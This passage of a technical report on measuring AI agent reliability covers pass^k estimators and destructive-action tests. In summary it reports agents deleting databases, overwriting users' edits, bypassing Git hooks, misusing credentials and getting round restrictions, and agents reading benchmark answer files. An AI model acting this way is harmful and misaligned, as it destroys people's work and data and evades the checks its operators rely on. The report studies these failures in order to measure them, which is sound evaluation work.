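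A test that generates only one action can miss damage, because an agent may list the files first and delete them next. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 extended the test to eight actions, after preliminary experiments in which under 2% of continuations first did damage after the eighth action. When the agent read a file, the simulation returned the real file from the original session. For other commands, Opus 4.7 generated the response, following a long description of the environment that kept its answers consistent between trials. Anthropic also drew the transcripts from several models and averaged the results across them.

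Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to take a destructive action, but its actions tended to do wider damage, for example to shared databases instead of local code. Both were more destructive than Claude Opus 4.8, which had come out less than two weeks earlier, so destructiveness evidently does not fall steadily from one release to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 had reported substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than for Opus 4.7.

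The judge in the June test was also Opus 4.7. It saw only the agent's commands, not its reasoning or commentary, so it could not be persuaded by the agent, but it also could not assess disclosure. The judge may have been lenient, since the Fable 5.1 card implies that Opus 4.7 graded transcripts slightly more generously when told that Claude had written them. Because every agent in the comparison was a Claude model, leniency would probably lower all the scores more than it would change their order.

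Anthropic says destructive behaviour is rare in absolute terms, with 1–2% of sessions flagged. This figure is hard to convert into a per-run risk because a session can contain many runs, a flag is not a confirmed case, and the category includes bypassing Git hooks (automatic checks on a change), which by itself deletes nothing. If the detector's specificity were 99%, false flags alone could produce a figure of 1%.

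### OpenAI's test of overwritten work

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the narrower problem that led to its test. OpenAI's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the run. An agent that finds unexpected changes in a file may restore the version it remembers and so erase the user's work. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model when it did not revert them. It then created an evaluation to check whether the training had worked.

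According to the GPT-5.6 card, the agent in the test must complete a task without overwriting changes and data that testers have placed in its way. The card reports two scores for GPT-5.5 and for the three GPT-5.6 models, from the largest, Sol, to the smallest, Luna.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
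| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

OpenAI describes Sol's avoidance score as slightly below GPT-5.5's. If the scores are shares of runs, failures rose from 12% with GPT-5.5 to 17% with Sol, an increase of about 40%. The combined score doesn't show this increase because Sol completed the task in a larger share of the runs where it avoided overwriting. The avoidance score is therefore the better measure of the risk of data loss, while the combined score helps check that the agent isn't avoiding damage by doing nothing.

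Some of the decline may come from a change in prompting. OpenAI had tested and deployed earlier models with extra instructions to be careful, and trained the GPT-5.6 models to work without them. The decline may also be due to chance, since the card doesn't give the number of runs, and with 100 runs per model a five-point difference would be unremarkable. The test also covers only one kind of destructive action, so a model could score 1.00 and still delete a production database that no user had been editing.

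### Why these are not deployment rates

OpenAI deliberately put a conflict into its tests, so the 17% rate is not an estimate of how often GPT-5.6 Sol destroys someone's work in ordinary Codex runs. Anthropic likewise wrote its production scenarios to be tempting. In the earlier formula for per-run risk, these tests measure q, the risk in a few dangerous scenarios, but not w, the share of real runs that resemble them, which nobody has published. If destructive actions happened only in real runs that resembled Anthropic's production test, and in 0.3% of those, there would be 3 per million runs when one run in 1,000 resembled the test and 150 per million when one in 20 did.

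The choice of scenarios can move a measured rate almost anywhere between 0% and 100%. When Anthropic gave its models computer tasks behind a login screen without a password, every model tried to get credentials in 100% of runs. A classifier for clear-cut credential misuse flagged 0.43% of episodes across all of Mythos 5.1's training, and none in a fixed set of older training environments. The definitions differ somewhat, but most of the gap must come from the scenarios. The PocketOS deletion also began with the misuse of a credential.

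Monitoring of real use gives far lower figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions within the company. The rate per run could be higher, because a completion may be only one step of a run. If each tool call were a separate completion, a session of 25 calls could have a risk of up to about 1 in 400.

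Provoked rates are useful mainly for comparisons. If two agents fail 8.2% and 0.8% of the time on the same scenarios, 300 runs of each will produce about 25 and 2 failures, which is enough to tell them apart. If both rates were a thousand times lower, as they might be in ordinary use, the same comparison would take 300,000 runs of each. With provoked rates, a developer can check within a day whether a new version has become worse or a training fix has worked, and can read the failures to see what went wrong. Anthropic's broader automated audit runs about 4,100 investigations per model from some 2,100 scenario descriptions. Anthropic also considers the audit's scores useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on the mix of scenarios.

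A model that appears safer in a fair comparison can still be riskier in deployment. All the versions of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used appeared safer than Opus 4.6 on every test that isolated the model's own tendencies. Yet Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all from earlier versions, and judged that the model probably posed more alignment-related risk than any it had released before. Staff had given the more capable model harder work, wider access and less supervision. For example, an agent that encounters a dangerous situation in 1 of every 100 runs, and does damage in 1% of those situations, has a per-run risk of 1 in 10,000. If its successor does damage in only 0.3% of such situations, but people trust it enough that it encounters one in every 10 runs, the risk triples to 3 in 10,000.

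## All-of-k success: how it is computed and what it shows

All-of-k success, or pass^k, is the probability that k independent runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, their benchmark of simulated customer service, because a company that lets an agent handle refunds needs it to get the same request right every time. An agent built on GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of its runs on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

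If a task has success rate r, then k independent runs all succeed with probability rᵏ, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ. Averaging each quantity over the tasks gives two scores:

pass^k = average of rᵏ

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

Both equal the ordinary average success rate when k is 1. As k grows, pass^k falls and pass@k rises.

Pass@k, the older measure, comes from code generation, where a programmer can ask for ten attempts and use automatic tests to find one that works. In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, points out that it can easily make an agent look better than it is. A twenty-sided die that "succeeds" by rolling a 20 has a pass@100 of 99.4%, although it works one time in twenty. Brooker accepts pass@k for simple tasks with a reliable checker and no person waiting. It makes little sense for destructive actions,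 because a successful second attempt does not restore a database that the first one deleted.

The names pass^k and pass@k differ by one character, and people do mix them up. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, label τ-bench's 25% result "pass@8", which would mean that GPT-4o failed all eight trials on three quarters of the tasks.

### Estimating pass^k from a limited number of runs

Nobody knows a task's true success rate, so testers run the task n times and count the successes, c. The obvious estimate of rᵏ is (c/n)ᵏ, the plug-in estimate, but on average it is too high. Yao and colleagues use this one instead:

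C(c,k) / C(n,k)

Here C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. There are C(n,k) ways to pick k of the n runs, and each pick is all successes with probability rᵏ, so the expected number of all-success picks is C(n,k) × rᵏ. The actual number is C(c,k), since every run in such a pick has to come from the c successes. Dividing this number by C(n,k) gives an estimate whose expected value is exactly rᵏ. The same reasoning applied to failures gives 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k) for pass@k.

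Suppose a task has a true success rate of 0.8, so that eight runs all succeed with probability 0.8⁸ = 0.168. The table shows what a tester would estimate from ten runs.

| Successes in 10 runs | Chance of this result | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0 | 0.058 or less |
| 8 | 30.2% | 0.022 | 0.168 |
| 9 | 26.8% | 0.200 | 0.430 |
| 10 | 10.7% | 1 | 1 |
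| **Average over all results** | | **0.168** | **0.287** |

The plug-in estimate is about 70% too high on average, because lucky results raise it more than unlucky ones lower it. Nine successes give 0.430 and seven give 0.058, which average 0.244, well above the true value of 0.168.

The unbiased estimate is right only on average, though, and can be far off for a single task. *AgentWorld* (2026) takes an agent with eight successes in ten runs and interprets the resulting 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate on that task is 80%, the chance is 16.8%. Testers need to average the estimate over many tasks for the errors to cancel out. Eight real users would also mostly bring different tasks. If those tasks are random draws from the benchmark, the chance that all eight succeed is the average success rate to the eighth power, which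 is usually lower than pass^8.

When n equals k, the estimate for each task is either 0 or 1, and pass^k is the share of tasks that succeeded in every run. *Claw-Eval* (2026) computes it this way from three runs per task. This estimate is still unbiased but noisier than one based on more runs. Claw-Eval also gives partial credit, so its pass^3 depends on the score required to pass. Raising that threshold from 0.75 to 0.80 barely changed the ranking of models (a rank correlation of 0.93), but raising it to 0.90 changed the ranking noticeably (0.74).

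### Equal averages, different reliability

Two agents can both succeed in 90% of runs but have different pass^8 scores. If the first has a 90% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. If the second always solves the same 90% of tasks and never solves the rest, its pass^8 is 0.90. Most people would prefer the second agent because they can learn which tasks not to give it.

The difference follows from Jensen's inequality. If a curve bends upwards, the average of its values is at least as high as its value at the average. The curve rᵏ bends upwards for any k of 2 or more, so the average of rᵏ is at least mᵏ, where m is the average success rate. It also can't exceed m, because rᵏ is never larger than r. Together these give

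mᵏ ≤ pass^k ≤ m

The first agent is at the lower limit and the second is at the upper. For k = 2, pass^2 exactly equals m² plus the variance of the success rate across tasks. For a given average, then, an agent is more reliable when its failures are more concentrated in particular tasks. GPT-4o's failures on τ-bench were concentrated in this way. If it had had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been 2%. Its actual pass^8 was 25%, which means that it solved many tasks nearly every time.

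In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both succeeded in 44% of runs, but Sol had the higher pass^8 (0.18 versus 0.13) and Astra had the higher pass@8 (0.76 versus 0.64). The open-weight model GLM-5.2 succeeded in only 29% of runs, but its pass^8 of 0.16 was higher than Astra's.

Astra looks much steadier on other work. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of software engineering in unfamiliar codebases, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6% of runs and Astra in 23.4%. Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks and in at least one run on 36, compared with 9 and 47 for Opus. Consistency evidently depends on the tasks as well as the model.

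ExpertCrowd-SWE recommends Astra to a user who needs a single attempt to be right. That seems doubtful, since the average is the best guide to a single attempt at an unknown task, and Opus had the higher average. Astra's advantage would matter more to someone who repeats the same tasks and can find out which ones it handles.

A stable benchmark score doesn't show that an agent performs consistently on each task, because with enough tasks the variation averages out. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable overall score, moving by about 0.4 points between runs, but its results on individual tasks varied more than any other model's.

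### How large the gap is in practice

The desktop agent that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested is fairly typical, with a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Claude Opus 5 succeeded every time on 241 tasks, never on 106 and sometimes on the other 160. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.9%, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%, which is probably a little high because the study uses the plug-in estimate. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success but second on pass^20.

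Models are also inconsistent on questions that people find easy. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts in families of four close variants and tested 18 models on them. One question is how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and got every family right at least once in four. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and all the variants in a family.

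These figures probably overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because each family was built from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong. The exam also involves no tools, so it tests models, not agents. But an agent that works on a screen has to make many such judgements in every run.

Average success is lower on longer tasks, and pass^k presumably is too. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, three times with each of two scaffolds, for 23,392 runs in total. With the simpler scaffold, average success fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks that take two hours or more. The drop varied widely by type of work, with a partial-credit score falling from 0.90 to 0.44 on software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing.

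The study defines its "reliability decay curve" as pass^k plotted against task length, but the curves it reports show average success. Given these averages, the inequality above puts pass^3 between 44% and 76% on the shortest tasks and between 14% and 52% on the longest. These ranges overlap, so the averages alone don't show how much consistency fell.

### Princeton's twelve metrics

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) splits reliability into four parts and measures them with twelve metrics. Consistency is whether an agent's outcomes, sequences of actions and costs repeat from run to run. Robustness is how well it handles tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how often it breaks rules and how badly. The Princeton team tested 15 models from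 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, running each model five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Across 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

For a task with c successes in n runs, the outcome-consistency score is

(2c/n − 1)²

and the team averages it over tasks. This is 1 minus the observed variance of the outcomes, divided by the largest variance that outcomes of this kind can have. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The scale is symmetrical, so five failures also score 1.

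Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains a mistake in the first version of the formula. That version divided a variance estimate slightly larger than the observed variance by the largest variance possible at the task's own success rate. Any task with mixed results then got a negative score, which the software rounded up to zero, so four successes in five scored the same as three. The corrected score describes the observed runs, but it is slightly too high as an estimate of long-run behaviour. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs it will average 0.2.

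Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, predictability and robustness into one reliability score but leave safety out. They reason that safety violations are rare and severe, so an average might not show that an agent behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically 1% of the time. They therefore treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint.

This keeps other strengths from hiding a safety problem, but the safety score itself still contains an average. It is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a major one 1. An agent with major violations in 1% of tasks and an agent with minor violations in 4% both score 0.99, so a reader has to look at the two components separately to tell them apart. Five runs of 191 tasks also give only 955 runs per model, and a destructive action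 with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would most likely not appear in them.

### Objections

Pass^k may just be another measure of capability. An agent that always succeeds is also consistent, and one that averages 99% success must have a pass^8 of at least 92%. Average success and pass^k also often rank models similarly. *OpenGameEval* (2026) tested models on 84 programming tasks in a game engine and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between average success and all-of-5 success.

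Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument holds only near perfect accuracy, and that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks. The average is nearly enough to separate a strong model from a weak one, but a buyer usually has to choose between models of similar strength, and all-of-k success can rank those differently, as it did in FinancialAuditBench and ExpertCrowd-SWE. Even with near-perfect accuracy, rare failures can matter over many trials, since an average of 99.99% is compatible with a pass^10,000 of 37%.

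Another complaint about the Princeton formula is that an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. The least accurate model on the Princeton tracker succeeded in 16.7% of runs but scored 0.80 on outcome consistency, the fifth-highest score among fifteen models. The lowest score, 0.55, went to a model with 50.3% accuracy. The team designed the formula this way to keep consistency separate from capability, and argues that failures on a fixed set of tasks are easier to debug and guard against.

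That is reasonable, but it makes one of the team's findings harder to interpret. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task. Part of the explanation may be that smaller models have more tasks they never solve. Pass^k avoids this problem by scoring such tasks zero, though it then mixes capability and consistency. Reporting pass@k next to it helps, because the gap between the two scores comes only from tasks that a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

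Mistakes in the benchmark can also make an agent look less reliable than it is. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Accuracy was much higher on the clean tasks, but consistency did not reliably improve. A task with a wrong answer key fails every time, which the Princeton formula scores as consistent. Removing such a task therefore need not raise the consistency score, although it would raise pass^k.

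Ambiguous instructions are more likely to produce mixed results, since an agent may guess the intended meaning in one run and miss it in the next. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions of their desktop tasks to state what the automatic checker was looking for. GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 61.2% to 67.3%, and Kimi 2.5's from 35.7% to 38.2%. Ambiguity explains only part of the inconsistency, because GPT-5 still had mixed results on some tasks with the clearer instructions. It succeeded in 68.1% of runs, about ten points above its pass^3. Real users write ambiguous instructions too, so removing all the ambiguity from a test may make the agent look more reliable than it will be in use.

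Errors can also inflate scores. The Princeton team audited its GAIA setup and found that agents could read the correct answers in a file in their working directory or look them up on websites that host copies of the benchmark.

### Harmless failures and deletions

Pass^k counts each run only as a success or a failure, so an unfinished report and a deleted database lower it equally. In the invented results for five scenarios near the start of this report, the agent deleted a live database in one of its four attempts to repair a staging login. The agent's pass^2 over the five scenarios is 0.53, and neither this nor any other value of pass^k would change if that run had failed harmlessly.

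*BizAgentBench* (2026) checks whether an agent reached the goal, followed the required process and respected protections, and counts a run as a strict success only if it did all three. Models respected the protections in 87.3% to 100% of runs and followed the process in 18.7% to 96.0%. Without separate scores for each requirement, a reader could not tell that most failures were in reaching the goal or following the process, which are less worrying than failures to respect protections.

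For destructive actions, the natural counterpart of pass^k is all-of-k safety, the probability that none of k independent runs of the same scenario contains a destructive action, averaged over scenarios. With the scenario risks qₛ and shares wₛ from the formula for per-run risk,

all-of-k safety = w₁(1 − q₁)ᵏ + w₂(1 − q₂)ᵏ + … + wₘ(1 − qₘ)ᵏ

If d of a scenario's n runs were destructive, the unbiased estimate of all-of-k safety for that scenario is C(n−d,k)/C(n,k). For the invented agent with k = 2, the login scenario scores 0.5 and the other four score 1, so the average is 0.90. If the destructive login run had failed harmlessly instead, the average would have been 1. An agent that does nothing also scores 1, so testers should report all-of-k safety together with pass^k.

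*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to a wider class of unsafe actions in office work, such as revealing a colleague's resignation in a shared calendar. Four models each attempted 110 tasks five times. The table gives the share of tasks with no violation in any of the five runs, for all tasks and for the 34 that involve file operations such as cleaning up or merging documents.

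| Model | Safe in all five runs, all tasks | Safe in all five runs, file tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.7% | 32 of 34 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37.3% | 19 of 34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.6% | 11 of 34 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 7 of 34 |

If only one safe run in five had been required, DeepSeek (51.8%) would have ranked ahead of Gemini (46.4%). Models would probably handle a larger share of tasks safely in ordinary office work, because Li and colleagues kept only tasks on which another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually acted unsafely. Like the developers' own destructive-action tests, BARC-Bench is better for comparing models than for predicting how often they will do damage.

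The judge's mistakes also compound over the five runs. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe runs, independently each time, a perfectly safe agent would score 0.95⁵, or 77%, not far above Astra's 72.7%. In a sample of 300 runs, BARC-Bench's judge agreed with the majority of human reviewers 90% of the time, and Li and colleagues then used the reviewers' feedback to improve it. Some of Astra's apparent violations could therefore be the judge's errors, though these probably recur on the same ambiguous tasks and so compound less than in this example.

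Jensen's inequality also applies to safety. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) tested coding agents against attacks and found at least one compromised run in 46.0% of task-scaffold combinations after one run and in 55.0% after four. If every combination had carried the same 46% risk, about 91% would have been compromised at least once in four runs. Most combinations must therefore have been compromised almost always or almost never, although *V³AST-Bench* warns that four clean runs do not prove a combination safe.

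All-of-k safety can also rate two agents differently when they do the same amount of damage. Take the earlier pair of agents with an average per-run risk of 1 in 10,000, one equally risky in all 1,000 scenarios and the other dangerous in only one. If each scenario runs 10,000 times, both agents would cause about 1,000 destructive runs. The first agent's all-of-10,000 safety is 37%, because its deletions are spread over most of the scenarios, while the second agent's is 99.9%, because all its deletions happen in one. To estimate how many deletions to expect, an operator still needs the per-run risk.

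## Choosing k and the number of runs per task

Benchmarks report all-of-k success for k from 3 to 20. Several ways to choose k are reasonable, and they can give very different values for the same agent.

### Grounds for choosing k

The most natural k is the number of times one user repeats a task. A payroll clerk who has an agent reconcile the same accounts every working day for a month needs about 20 successes in a row, so k should be about 20.

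The test runs should then vary in the way the clerk's runs do. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) notes that runs can share hidden conditions, such as a prompt template or the state of a cache, and that this raises the chance of k successes in a row. Suppose an agent works perfectly on nine days out of ten and fails all day on the tenth. Eight runs all succeed 90% of the time if they are done on the same day, but 43% of the time if they are done on eight different days. A tester who does all the runs in one afternoon would, on average, overestimate how reliably the agent works for the clerk.

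A buyer may instead start from a required success rate. A task with success rate r has an even chance of passing all k runs when

k = ln 0.5 / ln r ≈ 0.69 / (1 − r)

Pass^k is therefore roughly a count of the tasks whose per-run success rate is above a threshold, which is 79% for k = 3, 92% for k = 8 and 97% for k = 20. A buyer who needs 99% success on each task should use a k of about 69, and one who needs 99.9% should use about 690.

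Comparing results with published scores usually requires a smaller k. Yao and colleagues went up to k = 8, while *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of industrial data analysis, used k = 3. Testers can't convert a pass^3 score into a pass^8 score without knowing how success rates vary across tasks. With eight runs per task, however, they can calculate pass^k for every k up to 8, so comparability is mainly a reason to do more runs.

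The last consideration is how well a given k separates two agents, which depends on how the agents differ. *One Success Isn't Reliability* reports that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra had average success rates of 66.5% and 58.3%, with non-overlapping 95% intervals, but were nearly tied at k = 20. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had overlapping intervals on average success, but Astra's pass^20 was more than twice Sol's.

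### Rankings change with k, and with the estimator

The next table lists eight models from the same study in order of average success. The third column gives the share of tasks solved in all 20 runs, which is the unbiased estimate of pass^20. The fourth gives the published pass^20.

| Model | Average success | Solved in all 20 runs | Published pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
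| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 16.2% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 20.1% | 25.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 13.8% | 15.5% |

Qwen3.8-27B succeeds far more often than Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 has nearly twice as many tasks that it solves every time. The ranking of Kimi-K3 and Opus 4.6 depends on the estimator. *One Success Isn't Reliability* uses the plug-in estimate because the unbiased one gives zero to any task with fewer than k successes, which hides differences between weak models on hard tasks. That is a fair objection, but the plug-in estimate raises several of these models' scores by four to six points. Opus 5's published figure exactly equals its share of tasks solved in all 20 runs, so that row seems to use the unbiased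 estimate instead. If so, the published gap between Opus 5 and Astra is slightly too small.

### How noisy the estimate is

The unbiased estimate, C(c,k)/C(n,k), requires at least k runs per task. For a single task with success rate r, its variance is

Var = Σⱼ [C(k,j) × C(n−k, k−j) / C(n,k)] × r^(2k−j) − r^(2k)

where j goes from 0 to k. The formula comes from picking two groups of k runs at random. The square bracket is the probability that the groups have j runs in common. Together they then contain 2k − j different runs, which all succeed with probability r^(2k−j).

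When n = k, there is only one possible group, so the task scores 1 with probability rᵏ and 0 otherwise, and the variance is rᵏ(1 − rᵏ). The table gives the standard error, the square root of the variance, for one task at k = 8.

| Success rate r | True pass^8 | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.168 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.430 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
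| 0.95 | 0.663 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.923 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

Scores for single tasks are close to useless at these run counts. *AgentWorld* ran each combination of task and simulated customer personality 16 times, and pass^8 for checking refund eligibility ranged from 0.23 to 0.50 across personalities. These scores correspond to 14 and 15 successes out of 16, a difference of one run.

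Averaging over tasks reduces the standard error. With 100 tasks that all have a success rate of 0.9, the standard error is 0.050 for eight runs per task, 0.031 for 16 and 0.021 for 32. Whether the extra runs would be better used on new tasks is a separate question.

Small subsets of tasks remain a problem. Peng and colleagues ran 13 agents three times on each task, and 11 of them had a pass^3 of zero on the 18 tasks that required switching to a different analysis partway through. An agent that solved each of those tasks half the time would score zero about 9% of the time, so a zero is weak evidence by itself. The zeros here are believable because the 13 agents together completed only 6 of their 234 first attempts.

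With n = k, the score also doesn't reflect partial improvement. If a change to an agent raises a task from one success in three runs to two, pass^3 stays the same. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore compare settings task by task with two tests. McNemar's test compares the number of tasks that became fully reliable with the number that are no longer fully reliable, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test also detects smaller changes in the number of successes.

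Even the average needs many runs to rank two agents with similar scores. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) simulated two models that averaged 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. With 80 runs per question, the better model came out ahead 84% of the time, and it took about 199 runs per question to reach 95% confidence. In the paper's tests on competition mathematics, rankings by pass^k took longer to settle than rankings by the average. But both were compared with a final ranking based on the average, which gave the average an advantage.

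### Small k and rare destructive actions

Values of k between 3 and 20 suit agents that fail often but give almost no information about rare destructive actions. If every scenario has a risk of 1 in 10,000 per run, all-of-8 safety is 0.9999⁸, or 0.9992, which most benchmarks would round to 100%.

| Per-run risk | All-of-8 safety | All-of-100 safety | All-of-1,000 safety | Runs for an even chance of seeing one event |
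|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9920 | 0.905 | 0.368 | about 690 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9992 | 0.990 | 0.905 | about 6,900 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.99992 | 0.999 | 0.990 | about 69,000 |

A large benchmark does not solve this. With 500 scenarios and eight runs of each, an agent with a risk of 1 in 10,000 per run has a 67% chance of a perfect all-of-8 score. An agent with a tenth of that risk has a 96% chance, so both will usually score 100%.

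All-of-8 safety also can't show whether the risk is spread out or concentrated. One of the two agents described earlier has its risk spread over all 1,000 scenarios and the other has all its risk in a single scenario, yet their true all-of-8 scores are 0.9992 and 0.9994. Their all-of-10,000 scores are far apart, but computing the unbiased estimate of those scores would take at least 10,000 runs of every scenario.

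### Extrapolating beyond the number of runs

A model of how success rates vary across tasks can give an estimate for k larger than n. One older method for pass@k fits a straight line to log pass@k against log k and extends the line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains that this often goes wrong because the points used to fit the line all come from the same runs and have different variances, and because a trend that dominates at small k may be irrelevant at large k.

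They assume instead that the success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The number of successes c in n runs of a task then follows the beta-binomial distribution:

P(c) = C(n,c) × B(c+α, n−c+β) / B(α,β)

Here B is the beta function. The tester finds the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. The tasks can have different numbers of runs. The expected k-th power of the success rate, which is the predicted pass^k, is then

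pass^k = α/(α+β) × (α+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (α+k−1)/(α+β+k−1)

For a quick fit by hand, a tester can use the average success rate m and the estimated pass^2, which give

α + β = (m − pass^2) / (pass^2 − m²)

and α = m(α + β). Suppose an agent averages 0.80 and has a pass^2 of 0.72. Then α + β = 0.08/0.08 = 1, so α is 0.8 and β is 0.2. The model predicts a pass^8 of 0.56, which the tester can check against the data if there are at least eight runs per task. It predicts a pass^1,000 of 0.22, which the tester cannot check.

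Another model can fit the same data but make very different predictions. Suppose that 40% of tasks succeed every time and that the success rates of the other 60% follow a beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 0.5.

| k | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One beta distribution | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| 40% perfect, the rest beta | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

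With 100 tasks and eight runs of each, the standard error of pass^8 is about 0.05, so the tester could not tell whether a prediction of 0.56 or one of 0.58 was correct. But at k = 1,000, the second prediction is almost twice the first.

The predictions diverge because pass^k at large k depends almost entirely on tasks with success rates very close to 1, and eight runs are too few to distinguish 99% from 100%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows for pass@k that if success rates follow a beta distribution, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts eventually falls in proportion to k^(−α). By the same argument, pass^k falls in proportion to k^(−β). A single beta distribution therefore predicts that pass^k will go to zero, even if some tasks never fail.

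Kazdan and colleagues tested their method against 10,000 real samples per problem, and it predicted pass@k as well as or better than the older methods at every budget they tried. That is good evidence for the method on their datasets, but success rates do not always follow a beta distribution. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-5.4 averaged 65.4% and solved 128 tasks in all 20 runs. The beta distribution that matches those two figures has α ≈ 0.66 and β ≈ 0.35, and it predicts 27 tasks with no successes, but there were 45. The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra predicts 149, and there were 147.

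Extrapolation is shakier still for destructive actions, because there are so few events to fit. The same model applies if the risk q of each scenario follows a beta distribution with parameters a and b. All-of-k safety is then the expected value of (1 − q)ᵏ, or

b/(a+b) × (b+1)/(a+b+1) × … × (b+k−1)/(a+b+k−1)

Suppose a tester runs 100 scenarios ten times each and sees one destructive run. One possible fit, with a = 1 and b = 999, spreads moderate risks over most scenarios. Another, with a = 0.01 and b = 9.99, makes nearly all scenarios practically safe and a few very dangerous. Both have an average risk of 1 in 1,000. They predict that 99.0% and 99.3% of scenarios, respectively, will get through ten runs without damage. The observed result is only 1.4 times as likely under the first fit as under the second. But all-of-1,000 safety is 50% under the first fit and 95% under the second, so all-of-k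 safety is much more sensitive to the choice of model than average risk is.

### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior, a distribution describing the tester's beliefs about the success rate before the test, and updates it with the results. Hariri and colleagues recommend this instead of pass@k. With a uniform prior, which treats all success rates as equally likely, the estimate for a task with c successes in n runs is (c + 1)/(n + 2). Ranking models by this estimate gives the same order as ranking them by their average success rate, but the method also provides a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. Calculating this interval doesn't require a large sample.

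Their ranking rule gives neighbouring models the same rank when the data cannot separate them. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, 20 models received only 11 distinct ranks after 80 runs per question. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a more cautious option of ranking models by the lower end of the interval. An agent with a good score from a handful of runs would then rank below one with a slightly lower score from hundreds. This seems sensible for safety, where overrating an agent usually does more harm than underrating it.

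The same approach can estimate pass^k. For a task with eight successes in eight runs, the uniform prior gives an expected pass^8 of 9/17, or 0.53, where the unbiased estimate is 1. With seven successes, it gives 0.26 instead of 0. These estimates are less extreme and can be computed for any k. At k = 1,000, however, the estimate for the task with eight successes is 9/1,009, or 0.9%, and it comes almost entirely from the prior because eight runs provide very little evidence about a thousand.

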